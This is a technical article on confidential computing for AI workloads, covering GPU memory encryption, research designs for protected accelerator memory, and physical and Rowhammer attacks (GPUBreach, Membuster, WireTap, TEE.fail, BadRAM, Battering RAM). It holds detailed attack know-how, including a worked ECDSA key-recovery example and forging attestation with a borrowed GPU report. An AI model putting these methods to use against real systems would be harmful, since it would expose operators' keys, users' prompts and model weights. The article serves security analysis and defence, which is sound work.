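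Even a successful tap would expose only the data on one GPU while that GPU was running. If the model were split evenly across eight GPUs, the attacker would get about an eighth of the weights, along with whatever prompts were being processed. They would have to open another package to get the next eighth.

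## Encrypting the accelerator's own memory: the RTX PRO 6000 and research designs

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is a plug-in card with 96 GB of GDDR7 memory. Its memory chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU, so an attacker can reach their wires without opening the GPU's package. NVIDIA (2025) states in the August release notes for its confidential-computing software that the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and this external memory. NVIDIA makes no such statement in the entries for the H200 and B200, whose HBM is inside the package.

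The notes list the card only for NVIDIA's single-GPU mode, which limits each confidential virtual machine to one GPU. NVIDIA calls that limit temporary. For now, the model and the users' data have to fit together in 96 GB, which can hold at most 192 billion weights at four bits each.

Tapping GDDR7 would still be harder than tapping a memory module in a socket. The workstation versions of the card have 512 data wires that each carry 28 billion bits a second, according to NVIDIA's architecture paper, which is several times the rate of a DDR5 module's wires. GDDR7 also uses three voltage levels instead of the usual two, so a recorder has to measure each signal more finely. But an attacker can buy cards, practise on them and ruin a few, all without a chip laboratory.

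### What NVIDIA has published about the encryption

NVIDIA describes the memory encryption in one sentence of the release notes, without naming a cipher or claiming that the GPU detects altered data or old data put back. In a white paper written the same month, Nertney and Mandakolathur treat the details of encryption algorithms as out of scope and do not mention GDDR7. They write that the GPU uses 256-bit AES-GCM on every path in and out, but they are discussing PCIe analysers there, so the sentence is weak evidence about the memory.

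AES-GCM would need somewhere to store a tag and a nonce for every piece of memory. NVIDIA's datasheet, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025), lists 96 GB and 1,597 GB/s, while the workstation card has the same capacity and 1,792 GB/s. A slower memory clock explains the whole difference in bandwidth, since 1,597 GB/s over 512 wires is about 25 billion bits a second per wire instead of 28. Fetching an 8-byte tag with every 64 bytes would also reduce bandwidth by almost exactly the same 11%, but given the slower clock, this match is only weak evidence that the server card stores tags. NVIDIA also does not present either bandwidth figure as a measurement in confidential mode.

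AES-XTS is the more likely choice, because it needs no extra storage and server CPUs already use it for their memory. If the card uses it, someone recording the signals on the memory wires could tell when a location returned to an earlier value. This reveals little about model weights, since the GPU writes them once and then only reads them, though it might show that an owner had reloaded the same model at the same addresses under the same key. An attacker able to change the signals could do more, because the GPU would decrypt and accept a changed or outdated block.

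GDDR7's error-checking features are designed to catch accidental errors and don't protect memory integrity against an attacker. NVIDIA describes an error-correcting code built into each memory chip and a checksum (CRC) for data on the wires. Neither uses a secret key, so an attacker who replaces data on the wires can compute the right checksum for the replacement, and the memory chip will then calculate a valid error-correcting code for whatever it receives.

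NVIDIA has not published how much the memory encryption slows the GPU either. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists the RTX PRO 6000 among the GPUs with confidential computing in hardware, but its measurements come from servers with B300 GPUs. Those servers lost between 1% and 7.5% of their throughput on a 397-billion-parameter model. The B300 keeps its HBM in plaintext, so these results cannot include any slowdown from encrypting memory.

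### Which key does not rotate

According to the release notes, key rotation (replacing a key while the system runs) "is not currently supported in this mode for Blackwell". Although this directly follows the sentence on memory encryption, it probably refers to the session keys that protect PCIe traffic, because the B200's entry contains the same statement and the B200 has no memory key.

According to the release notes, neither Blackwell's single-GPU mode nor Hopper's eight-GPU mode could replace session keys automatically at the time, which qualifies Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that NVIDIA's software does so. For the Hopper mode, NVIDIA warns that someone with privileged access could collect ciphertext under one key and try to break it, and advises users to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine to get new keys. It also warns that transfers fail once a channel runs out of the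 unique numbers AES-GCM needs to encrypt each message. A 96-bit counter would never run out in practice, so presumably part of each number is fixed and only the rest counts messages.

NVIDIA has not said where the memory key comes from or how long it lasts. If the GPU generates a random key at each reset, as Gueron's engine for SGX does at boot, someone who later removes the memory chips gets only ciphertext that nobody can decrypt. If the GPU instead derives the same key from its fuses every time, an attacker could compare recordings from different sessions, and anyone who extracted the key could decrypt every recording ever made of the card's memory.

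Rotating a memory key also takes more work than rotating a session key, because the GPU would have to read everything in its memory, decrypt it with the old key, encrypt it with the new one and write it back. For 96 GB at the card's full bandwidth, that would take at least 0.12 seconds, during which the GPU could do little else.

### What the same protection would cost at HBM speeds

NVIDIA leaves HBM in plaintext because it trusts the package and wants full speed. The illustrative figures below give a rough estimate of the hardware needed to encrypt HBM and don't describe any maker's design.

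An AES pipeline is a circuit arranged like an assembly line, so that a new 16-byte block can enter at every tick of the clock. At 2 GHz, one pipeline handles

`16 bytes × 2 billion per second = 32 GB/s`

The number of pipelines is the memory bandwidth divided by 32 GB/s. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM4 and 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each next-generation Rubin GPU, twelve times the bandwidth of the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition.

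| Memory (illustration) | Bandwidth | AES pipelines needed | Tags, at 8 bytes per 64-byte line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | About 50 | 12 GB |
| An accelerator with 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | About 250 | 12.5% of the data |
| Rubin, 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | About 600 | 36 GB |

AES with a 256-bit key scrambles each block in 14 rounds, and a pipeline needs a separate circuit for each round, so 600 pipelines contain 8,400 round circuits. AES-XTS also has to compute a tweak. If the GPU computed a new tweak for each 64-byte line, it would run AES five times for every four blocks of data, so it would need 750 pipelines instead of 600. These circuits take up space and power that a designer could otherwise use for arithmetic. They would also have to run continuously, because producing each token requires reading most or all of the active weights from memory.

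Encryption also delays each read. With AES-XTS, the GPU can't start decrypting a block until its ciphertext arrives, but a counter-based mode such as AES-GCM lets it compute the keystream while it waits, then XOR that with the ciphertext. GPUs tolerate delay better than CPUs because they keep thousands of threads ready and switch to another when one has to wait. Bandwidth is a harder limit for GPUs, and protecting integrity uses more of it than protecting confidentiality.

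An 8-byte tag per 64-byte line adds 12.5% to the data, so 288 GB of data needs the additional 36 GB shown in the table. If the tags had to share the existing 288 GB, there would be 256 GB for data and 32 GB for tags. The tags also add memory traffic. If the smallest possible transfer is 32 bytes, each tag fetch brings in four tags. A program that reads lines in order uses all four, so its traffic grows by 12.5%, while a program that reads scattered lines uses only one, so its traffic grows by 50%.

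Freshness adds still more overhead, because the GPU also has to store a counter for each line and protect the counters with a hash tree. Yang and Jog note in *LÆGIS* that SGX reserved 25% of enclave memory for this kind of data. The same share of a Rubin GPU's 288 GB would be 72 GB. The tree would also be taller. If each level covers eight times as much as the one below, 128 MB needs seven levels to reach a single root, and 288 GB needs eleven. Caching recently used parts of the tree on the chip shortens most checks, but a large model has far more lines than any such cache could cover.

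### Designs that exploit regular access

A CPU has to store and fetch many counters because any program may write to any line at any time. An accelerator's writes are more predictable. The host copies the weights in before the model runs, and nothing writes to them after that. Each layer of the network then fills a whole array with intermediate results before the next layer reads it. Researchers have used this regularity to avoid storing or fetching most of the counters.

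*Common Counters* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is based on the observation that GPU programs write to most of their memory the same number of times. For 2 MB of weights, or 32,768 lines of 64 bytes, an ordinary design with 8-byte counters stores 256 KB of identical counters. In the paper's design, the GPU checks after each copy from the host and after each program whether all the lines in a region have equal counts. If they do, it uses one shared number, which is small enough to keep on the chip. Otherwise it uses the individual counters. In simulation, the protected GPU was on average a few per cent slower than an unprotected one.

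Other waste arises because a GPU spreads data over many partitions, each with its own memory controller. If the tag for a line is in a different partition from the line itself, the controllers have to exchange messages or keep duplicate copies. *PSSM* (Yuan, Awad and colleagues, 2021) assigns tags and counters by each partition's local addresses, which keeps them in the same partition as their data. Its simulated GPU also fetches tags and counters in small sectors, so it doesn't load a whole line to use a few bytes.

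*Plutus* (2023), by Abdullah, Zhou and Awad, avoids fetching many of the tags. GPU programs often reuse the same values, such as zeros. If the cipher scrambles a whole block when any of its ciphertext changes, a block that an attacker has altered decrypts to random data, which will almost never consist of those familiar values. So if a decrypted block is made up of recently used values, the GPU can accept it without checking the tag.

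Suppose the GPU stores 256 values of 32 bits each. A random 32-bit value matches one of them with probability 2⁸/2³², or 2⁻²⁴. All four values in a random 16-byte block match with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, much smaller than the 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of guessing an 8-byte tag. The method would fail with plain counter-mode encryption, where flipping a bit of ciphertext flips only the corresponding bit of plaintext. In simulation, *Plutus* achieved about 17% more throughput than the best earlier design for GPUs. The method helps least with data that rarely repeats, which may include the weights of a large model.

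Accelerators designed only for neural networks allow a bigger saving, because the chip itself controls what moves in and out of memory and when. *MGX* (Hua, Umar, Zhang and Suh, 2022) uses this to get rid of stored counters by having the chip work out each version number from its progress through the program.

Suppose an accelerator is processing its 500th request. Layer 3 writes its results, and the chip encrypts and tags them with version 500. Layer 4 always reads results that layer 3 wrote during the same request, so the chip can check the tag using 500 without looking anything up. If an attacker puts back the results from request 499, the tag won't match. The weights keep one version number until somebody loads a new model. Because the version numbers never leave the chip, an attacker can't roll them back, and the design needs no tree.

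*MGX* also attaches tags to larger blocks. One 8-byte tag per 4,096 bytes adds 0.2% to the data instead of 12.5%, or about 0.56 GB for 288 GB. This works when the chip always reads the whole block, as it usually does with a layer's weights. A program that needed only 64 bytes would have to fetch all 4,096 to check the tag. In simulations, *MGX* cut the average slowdown caused by memory protection from 28% to 4% for neural-network accelerators and from 33% to 5% for graph-processing accelerators.

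The same four researchers built a prototype of the idea in *GuardNN* (2022) on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. They gave the accelerator a small set of instructions, none of which can send unencrypted user data or weights to the host. A malicious host can still cause a wrong result by issuing the wrong instructions, but it cannot extract plaintext. With confidentiality protection on, inference ran about 3% slower.

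These results don't transfer directly to data-centre GPUs. A GPU runs arbitrary programs and has no built-in way to determine which write came last. Current language models also reuse memory less regularly. The software that serves them stores each user's intermediate results in pages, which it frees and reassigns as conversations end. A scheme like *MGX*'s would need trusted software to track each page's version. The weights would still be easier to handle, because reading them doesn't change their version numbers, even in models that select only some of their weights for each token.

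Outside researchers can rarely test such ideas on real GPUs. Gu and colleagues note that Graviton, a 2018 proposal for a GPU with its own TEE, could only be evaluated by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. They see more room to customise the hardware of other accelerators, including neural processing units (NPUs).

### Using HBM to protect other memory

With Graviton, researchers also began to assume that HBM inside the package is safe. Two recent designs build on that assumption. They leave HBM unencrypted and use it as trusted storage for information that protects data elsewhere.

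Yang and Jog study programs that need more memory than the GPU has. The driver moves pages between host memory and HBM as needed, and in confidential mode it encrypts every page that crosses PCIe. Both sides number the transfers in order, so the CPU can't encrypt a page until it knows when that page will be sent. On real hardware, they measured the CPU's encryption at only 1.3 GB/s. In one neural-network test, encryption took more than 70% of the time the CPU spent serving the GPU's page requests.

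In *LÆGIS*, a table in HBM stores a separate number for each page. The CPU can then encrypt pages early and in any order, and the GPU still rejects an old copy because its number doesn't match the table. A CPU design would need a hash tree to protect such a table, but *LÆGIS* doesn't because the table is already in trusted memory. With one 12-byte number for each 2 MB page, a table for a tebibyte of host memory would take about 6 MB. In simulation, programs ran 2.22 times as fast on average as in the existing confidential mode.

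*BOLT* uses HBM to hide which data a program looks up. Encryption alone does not hide this, so someone who taps the wires of an encrypted GDDR7 card can probably still see which locations the GPU uses. *BOLT* keeps a table of data locations in HBM and the data itself in host memory, divided into bins. For each lookup, the accelerator reads a whole bin and then moves the data to a new random location. An FPGA prototype answered queries up to 480 times as fast as earlier systems that hide access patterns.

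Both designs get their speed by trusting everything inside the package. If an attacker changed the contents of HBM, the *LÆGIS* table could no longer reliably detect old pages.

### Changing memory without touching it

An attacker can sometimes change memory contents without access to the wires. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this attack in *GPUBreach* to take over an entire NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, from an ordinary program.

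Lin and colleagues targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where in physical memory each program's data lies. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as the data. They found a way to make the driver place one of their own program's page tables on a memory row they knew to be vulnerable to bit flips. A flipped bit then redirected one entry to a second page table, which their program could rewrite to read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

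They used this access to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library and to read a language model's weights. They altered a single branch in NVIDIA's matrix library, which cut the accuracy of image and other models from as much as 80% to zero. They also gained full control of the host computer by corrupting data that the GPU driver trusted. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing notice on Rowhammer.

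The attack required the GPU's error correction to be off. Two cloud providers offered GPUs of this class with it off by default, and turning it on can slow the GPU by up to 10% and reduce its usable memory by about 6%. The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. A GPU in confidential mode serves only one virtual machine, so the malicious program would already have to be inside that virtual machine. The A6000 is older than NVIDIA's confidential mode. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a server GPU with HBM, according to Lin and colleagues and to Yang and Jog.

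The effect of memory encryption on this attack would depend on the mode. With counter-mode encryption and no tag, flipping a ciphertext bit still flips the same plaintext bit, so an attacker could redirect a page-table entry much as before. With AES-XTS, the flip would scramble a whole 16-byte block, which holds two page-table entries, and the attacker could no longer predict where the 46-bit page number in each entry would point. Without a tag, however, the GPU could not detect the change and would still use the scrambled entries.

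## Reading the processor's memory bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

An attacker may be able to get the data on a GPU without touching the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on a confidential virtual machine on the host CPU. That virtual machine keeps its data in DDR modules, whose wires are the easiest in the server to tap. In 2025, researchers tapped them with cheap second-hand equipment and extracted a key that proves an Intel processor is genuine. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation checks while running AI workloads without protection.

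### What the host holds for the GPU

The virtual machine shares the session keys with the GPU and checks the GPU's attestation report before trusting it. A remote customer can't watch that check, so the customer must first confirm that the virtual machine is genuine and runs the expected software. Asad and Grunseid describe a customer verifying the virtual machine's quote (Intel's name for a signed attestation report) together with the GPU's report. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential virtual machines in clusters, puts the GPU's report inside a combined report for the whole server and treats the CPU as the anchor of trust.

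If the session keys leaked, someone recording the bounce buffer could decrypt the weights and prompts. AES-XTS protects a stored key fairly well, though, because the key's bits are random and an observer has no ciphertext of known content to compare the encrypted key with. A key is more exposed while a program is computing with it.

### From client to server SGX

Intel did not always use AES-XTS for SGX. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), SGX first appeared in PC processors, where Intel wanted to stop users from building devices to extract copyrighted video. The attacker owned the machine and could open it at leisure.

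Gueron's engine for those processors fed each line's version counter into the encryption, so writing the same data twice gave two different ciphertexts. *TEE Anchor* (2026) credits this feature with making client SGX resistant to the kind of attack that broke the server version. But the protected memory was small, at most 256 MB according to Goodin or 512 MB according to Chuang and colleagues.

Servers needed far more protected memory, as customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves. Johnson and colleagues also wanted programs written for a PC to run unchanged on a multiprocessor server. Chuang and colleagues give the server design's capacity as 1 TB. A hash tree over that much memory would have twelve levels, compared with seven for 128 MB, so Intel dropped the tree and moved to AES-XTS.

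Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel gave up integrity and freshness against hardware attacks in server SGX, keeping only limited confidentiality. Intel acknowledged this limit in 2021, more than four years before WireTap. Server SGX still provides confidentiality, integrity and freshness against malicious software, partly through a marker bit, stored beside the memory's error-correction data, that records whether SGX wrote a line. TDX also uses AES-XTS. It was not yet clear how much exploiting the weakness would cost.

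### Membuster: reading the addresses

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) introduced Membuster in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. As far as they knew, it was the first practical attack on an enclave through the memory bus. They attacked client SGX with its counters and tree intact, so the ciphertext was of no use to them. Instead, they recorded addresses, which a CPU has to send in plaintext because ordinary memory modules have no circuits to decrypt them.

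Lee and colleagues spied on a desktop machine with an Intel Core i5-8400 processor and one 8 GB DDR4 module. One of the programs they targeted was Hunspell, a spell checker. To check a word, Hunspell follows a chain of entries in its dictionary, so each word produces its own series of memory addresses. English dictionaries are public, so they could run the program themselves, note which addresses it accessed for each word, and look for the same patterns in the recording.

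The processor's cache hid many of the lookups. If the program had checked a word recently, the dictionary entries it needed were still in the cache, so checking the word again produced no memory traffic. Lee and colleagues changed the SGX driver to leave the dictionary less room in the cache, which raised the share of words they recovered from a document of 10,000 random words from 44% to 96%. *The Wizard of Oz* uses each distinct word about 15 times on average, and they recovered at most 21% of it this way. When they also kept pushing the dictionary out of the cache with other data, they recovered 85%. They ran each physical test only once because they had limited access to the analyser, which belonged to the memory maker SK Hynix.

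The software that splits a prompt into tokens also looks up pieces of text in a public vocabulary, usually on the CPU. It might leak in a similar way, but Lee and colleagues tested only the spell checker and Memcached, a program that stores data for quick lookup.

In the Membuster paper, Lee and colleagues list a purchase price of $170,000 for one of the analysers they surveyed, and later accounts give this figure as the cost of the Membuster equipment. Two other analysers cost $6,500 and $8,000 a month to rent, so even in 2019 an attacker who needed only a few seconds of recording could have spent much less than $170,000.

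### WireTap and TEE.fail: reading repeated data

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix developed TEE.fail (The Hacker News, 2025). Several of them had worked on WireTap shortly before. Both attacks exploit the repetition in AES-XTS, so the attacker can learn from the encrypted data as well as from the addresses.

WireTap used a passive interposer on 3rd-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025) puts the price of the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM, an attack from the same period, alters memory instead of only reading it. TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, still for under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues tested TEE.fail on 5th-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's notice on TEE.fail also lists 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

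The researchers' equipment recorded only one memory channel, but a server needs at least 16 before Intel's SGX or TDX will start, so they also took control of the operating system's kernel. This let them place the data they wanted on the module they were watching, keep it out of the cache, and pause the enclave at the right moments. The server's operator or a technician with administrator rights could do this, but an intruder with an interposer and no login could not. Confidential computing is sold as protection against such operators and technicians.

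One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. Goodin says the attack takes three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says 15. Once the attacker has the key, they don't need to connect the equipment again.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker reads | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | Client SGX, DDR4 | Addresses | Up to 96% of the words in a document |
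| WireTap | Server SGX, DDR4 | Repeated ciphertext | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX, DDR5 | Repeated ciphertext | Intel's certification key for that machine |
| TEE.fail | AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Repeated ciphertext | Signing keys of programs in the virtual machine |

### How repeated ciphertext gives away a signing key

Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, a standard signature scheme. ECDSA works with points on an elliptic curve, where adding two points gives another point on the curve. Everyone uses the same starting point G. The private key is a secret number d, and the public key is dG, the sum of d copies of G. Computing dG from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to get d back from dG.

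To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a number z and picks a new random number k. The signer computes the point kG, takes its horizontal coordinate as r, and then computes

`s = (z + r·d)/k mod n`

where n is a large prime that belongs to the curve, and r is also reduced modulo n. The signature consists of r and s. Dividing by a number modulo n means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when the two are multiplied together.

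The signer must use each k only once and keep it secret. Multiplying both sides of the formula by k gives s·k = z + r·d, modulo n. Subtracting z and dividing by r then gives the private key:

`d = (s·k − z)/r mod n`

The signature contains r and s, and anyone who has the message can compute z. Someone who learns k for a single signature can therefore compute d.

TEE.fail gets k from the way software computes kG. The program first makes a short table of multiples of G, then works through k a few bits at a time, adding the matching entry at each step. Suppose k is 7, or 0111 in binary, and the program takes two bits at a time, so the table has four entries. The program reads 01 and fetches G. It multiplies by four to make room for the next two bits, giving 4G, then reads 11 and adds 3G to reach 7G.

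At each step the program copies the chosen entry into the same working area of memory. AES-XTS turns each entry into its own ciphertext there, and into the same ciphertext every time that entry comes back. The attacker collects these in a dictionary, shown here with invented ciphertexts:

| Bits of k | Table entry | Ciphertext in the working area begins |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 8F 31 |
| 01 | G | 2C A7 |
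| 10 | 2G | D1 0E |
| 11 | 3G | 67 B4 |

If the interposer records 2C A7 followed by 67 B4, the attacker looks them up in the dictionary and gets 01 and 11, so k is 7. This requires no decryption, but the dictionary works only for this one address.

Suppose n = 23 and the signature has r = 3 and s = 6 for a message with z = 4. If k = 7, then s·k is 42. Subtracting 4 leaves 38, which is 15 modulo 23, and dividing by 3 gives d = 5. Substituting d = 5 into the signing formula gives z + r·d = 4 + 15 = 19, and dividing 19 by 7 modulo 23 gives s = 6, because 6 × 7 = 42 = 19 + 23.

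On a real curve, n and k are typically about 256 bits long, so the attacker has to recognise dozens of entries instead of two, but the table stays short. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key from a single signing operation.

Careful programmers already defend against attackers who can see addresses by writing constant-time code, in which neither the running time nor the sequence of addresses depends on the secret. Such a program might read every entry in the table and keep only the one it needs. This would thwart Membuster, but the entry that the program keeps still ends up in memory, where an attacker can identify it by its ciphertext.

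### What Intel's certification key unlocks

Intel's provisioning certification key (PCK) certifies a machine's attestation keys. SGX and TDX both rely on it, so one stolen PCK undermines both.

Chuang and colleagues watched the Intel enclave that uses the PCK and extracted the key. They then created an attestation key, certified it with the PCK, and could sign any quote. The machine they took the PCK from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully trusted machine, so even a customer who insists on the latest security updates would have accepted the forged quotes. Goodin notes that even a computer with another company's processor can send these quotes.

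Protecting the PCK alone would not solve the problem. The researchers also extracted a private key directly from the enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain service that encrypts its users' transactions, and used it to obtain the master key that all the service's nodes share. If an AI company gave every server the same model decryption key, breaking into one enclave could likewise unlock every copy of the weights.

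How an owner recovers from a stolen PCK is less clear. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's user forum, Elod asked which procedures Intel supports and how long they take. The account by Johnson and colleagues suggests that the answer depends on how many processors the server has. With one processor, the PCK comes from a secret in the fuses, which the owner can't replace. With several, it comes from keys that the processors generate at random, which the owner can delete before registering the server again. In both cases, verifiers have to stop accepting the old certificate, and an attacker who still has access to the machine can extract the new key the same way.

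### Borrowing a GPU's attestation

The forged quotes also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, although nobody extracted a key from a GPU. Chuang and colleagues attacked two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TDX virtual machines. One application hosted Jupyter notebooks for data analysis, and the other was a front end for a language model. The researchers, whom Goodin quotes as saying they did not own a GPU, combined forged TDX attestation with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. The checks passed while the workloads ran without any TEE.

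The trick works because the GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine that the GPU serves. Normally, approved software inside a genuine virtual machine would attest only to a GPU it had connected to, but an attacker who can forge the quote doesn't need to run that software. A fresh random number in each request would not prevent the attack, because the attacker could pass the number to the genuine GPU and return its signed answer.

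A user of such a service would see proof that a sealed GPU was handling the conversation, but the operator could read every prompt. A model owner who released the decryption key after this check would also expose the weights to the operator.

NVIDIA could include the identity of the connected virtual machine in the GPU's attestation report. This would stop attackers from using reports from GPUs they have no access to, but it would not keep the data secret unless the CPU's attestation were also sound. Prompts and weights pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so a fake virtual machine with a genuine GPU attached could still read them.

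In October 2025, NVIDIA told Goodin that it would give further details once the research was published. It does not appear to have announced such a fix since. The combined report in *C8s* lets a verifier check the CPU and GPU together, but trust in the report still depends on the CPU, so someone with a stolen PCK could forge a combined report that includes a borrowed GPU report.

### AMD's Ciphertext Hiding

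In an earlier ciphertext dictionary attack called Cipherleaks, a malicious hypervisor read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and recovered keys from repeated ciphertexts. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a defense called Ciphertext Hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext but doesn't stop someone from reading it off the wires outside the processor. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer on a Zen 5 system to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though its signing code is constant-time.

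Those keys belonged to software inside the virtual machine, so an attacker could not use them to forge AMD's attestation reports. But if the software were a web server for a language model, an attacker with its signing key could impersonate the server to new users. Meta, which uses SEV-SNP for AI features in WhatsApp, told Goodin that it has extra protections against such impersonation, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

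### What can be repaired

Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, according to Chuang and colleagues. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, also describes the fix as a hardware change. Intel recommends its optional integrity mode as additional protection against Battering RAM, but the mode doesn't protect against an attacker who only reads memory.

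Programmers can remove some of the repetition. Goodin says the researchers propose storing a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of sensitive data, so that each 16-byte block changes at every write, even when the data stay the same. The counter starts at a random value, so the attacker can't prepare a dictionary in advance. The method doubles the space the data take up, which is acceptable for a signing routine but not for a large model. It also helps only in programs rewritten to use it.

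The other remedy is to restrict which machines a verifier accepts. After WireTap, Secret Network stopped admitting new nodes and drew up a list of known, trusted ones. Other services have begun to check where a server is.

### Whose job it is to stop an interposer

NVIDIA's goal of stopping DDR interposers depends on other companies' processors. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the host CPU must have Intel TDX or AMD SEV, but both Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope. Intel kept that position in its notice on TEE.fail. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to trust controls such as those in Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but the researchers had just broken TDX's protection.

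Intel's main argument against fuller protection from physical attacks on memory is cost. A spokesman told Goodin that it would bring significant trade-offs in the total cost of owning a server, and the extra levels of the hash tree help explain why. AMD points out that SEV-SNP protects memory modules that someone removes and reads later, and that data centres have other layers of security. AMD also told Goodin that bus interposition is an attack on integrity. That description doesn't fit TEE.fail, because the researchers altered nothing on the bus, and AMD's own bulletin describes the attack as compromising confidentiality.

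People also disagree about what TEEs are for. Rob Stubbs, commenting on an article by the security writer Bruce Schneier, wrote that their main benefits are protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of what software is running. In his view, protection from physical threats requires the kind of tamper-resistant casing found on dedicated security modules. *Physical integrity* similarly argues that a random attacker cannot simply walk into a large cloud provider's data centre, and that it is reasonable to rely on this for most purposes.

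*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) itself argues the opposite, that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to withstand. Customers pay for confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the server, which has physical access to it. Marketing encourages them to expect this protection. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic stated in a post about securing chats that the enclave includes protections against physical attacks. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user can't verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement.

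Genkin's point weakens the argument that relies on guarded data centres. If the verifier accepts every genuine Intel processor, an attacker can use a PCK stolen elsewhere to pose as a server in a guarded data centre. Intel partly conceded this after WireTap, when it advised customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust and said that owners can identify their machines by certificate during attestation.

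Intel and AMD can reasonably exclude interposer attacks from their threat models, and Intel stated this exclusion years before the attacks. But a customer who accepts it can't rely on an attestation quote from an unknown machine to protect against the machine's operator. NVIDIA has set a goal for DDR memory that it can't meet on the Intel and AMD processors the researchers tested.

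## Altering the processor's memory: BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop

WireTap and TEE.fail only recorded memory traffic. An attacker who can also change what the memory returns can choose which ciphertext the processor decrypts without learning the key, because AES-XTS does not detect altered or outdated ciphertext.

### One memory location with two addresses

Each memory module carries a small configuration chip. The BIOS reads the module's speed, delays, layout and capacity from this chip when the server starts, according to heise online's *BadRAM*. In the 2024 BadRAM attack, the attacker rewrites the chip so that it reports more memory than the module has.

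If an 8 GB module reports 16 GB, the processor uses one more address bit than the module has, and the module ignores the extra bit. Addresses 3 GB and 11 GB then lead to the same memory cells, which makes them aliases.

Aliases defeat SEV-SNP's protection against the hypervisor. In its white paper, AMD promises "strong memory integrity protection" against a hypervisor that replays or remaps data. This protection relies on access control. The Reverse Map Table records who owns each page of memory, and the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's pages. In the example, the table protects the page at 3 GB, but its alias at 11 GB appears to be spare hypervisor memory. The processor therefore allows the hypervisor to write to the alias, which changes the virtual machine's page.

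Wilke (2025), one of the BadRAM researchers, writes in a dissertation that access restrictions keep out other software and memory encryption keeps out physical attackers. An alias lets the attacker get past the access restrictions, and the encryption cannot detect replay.

An attacker can copy a page's ciphertext through an alias and later put the old copy back, which the processor then decrypts to the page's earlier contents. This is more useful than writing random ciphertext, which only gives the virtual machine noise. According to CyberInsider, the researchers could replay and alter ciphertext and bypass SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of hardware.

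BadRAM doesn't always require physical access. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel could also carry it out if the server has a non-compliant memory module, such as one that lets software rewrite its configuration chip. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.3 out of 10 and released firmware that checks the memory configuration at boot.

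### Passing the check at boot

Intel's servers already had such a check. According to *Rogue Memory*, which reproduces the BadRAM researchers' account, TDX and server SGX are protected because trusted firmware looks for aliases at boot and the memory stores extra data about the protection status of each address.

Intel (2026) describes the extra data in *Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*. Each 64-byte line has an owner bit, which the processor sets when a confidential virtual machine writes the line and clears when other software does. If the hypervisor reads a line whose bit is set, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. If a confidential virtual machine reads a line whose bit is clear, it also gets a fixed pattern, and the processor marks the data as corrupt. A hypervisor with an alias therefore can't copy the ciphertext or put an old copy back.

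Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham designed Battering RAM (2025) to pass the boot checks. They built an interposer for about $50 that fits between the processor and a DDR4 module. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say the interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls when a switch is flipped. The firmware finds no aliases at boot because the interposer has not created any yet.

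On server SGX, the researchers gained access to any enclave's plaintext. Intel uses one memory key for all SGX enclaves on a processor. According to Keysight, the researchers captured ciphertext from a victim's enclave and replayed it into a new enclave they controlled. Because both enclaves use the same key, the processor decrypts the victim's data for the attacker's program if the address is also the same. The owner bit doesn't prevent this, because an enclave wrote the captured line, so the bit is set correctly.

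SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so ciphertext moved from one to another would decrypt to noise. The researchers therefore attacked attestation instead. When a virtual machine starts, AMD's secure processor computes a digest of its initial contents and stores this launch digest in encrypted memory. The researchers captured the encrypted digest of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a backdoored one was starting. The secure processor then signed a report identifying the backdoored machine as the legitimate one. SecurityWeek reports that the attack worked on fully patched systems.

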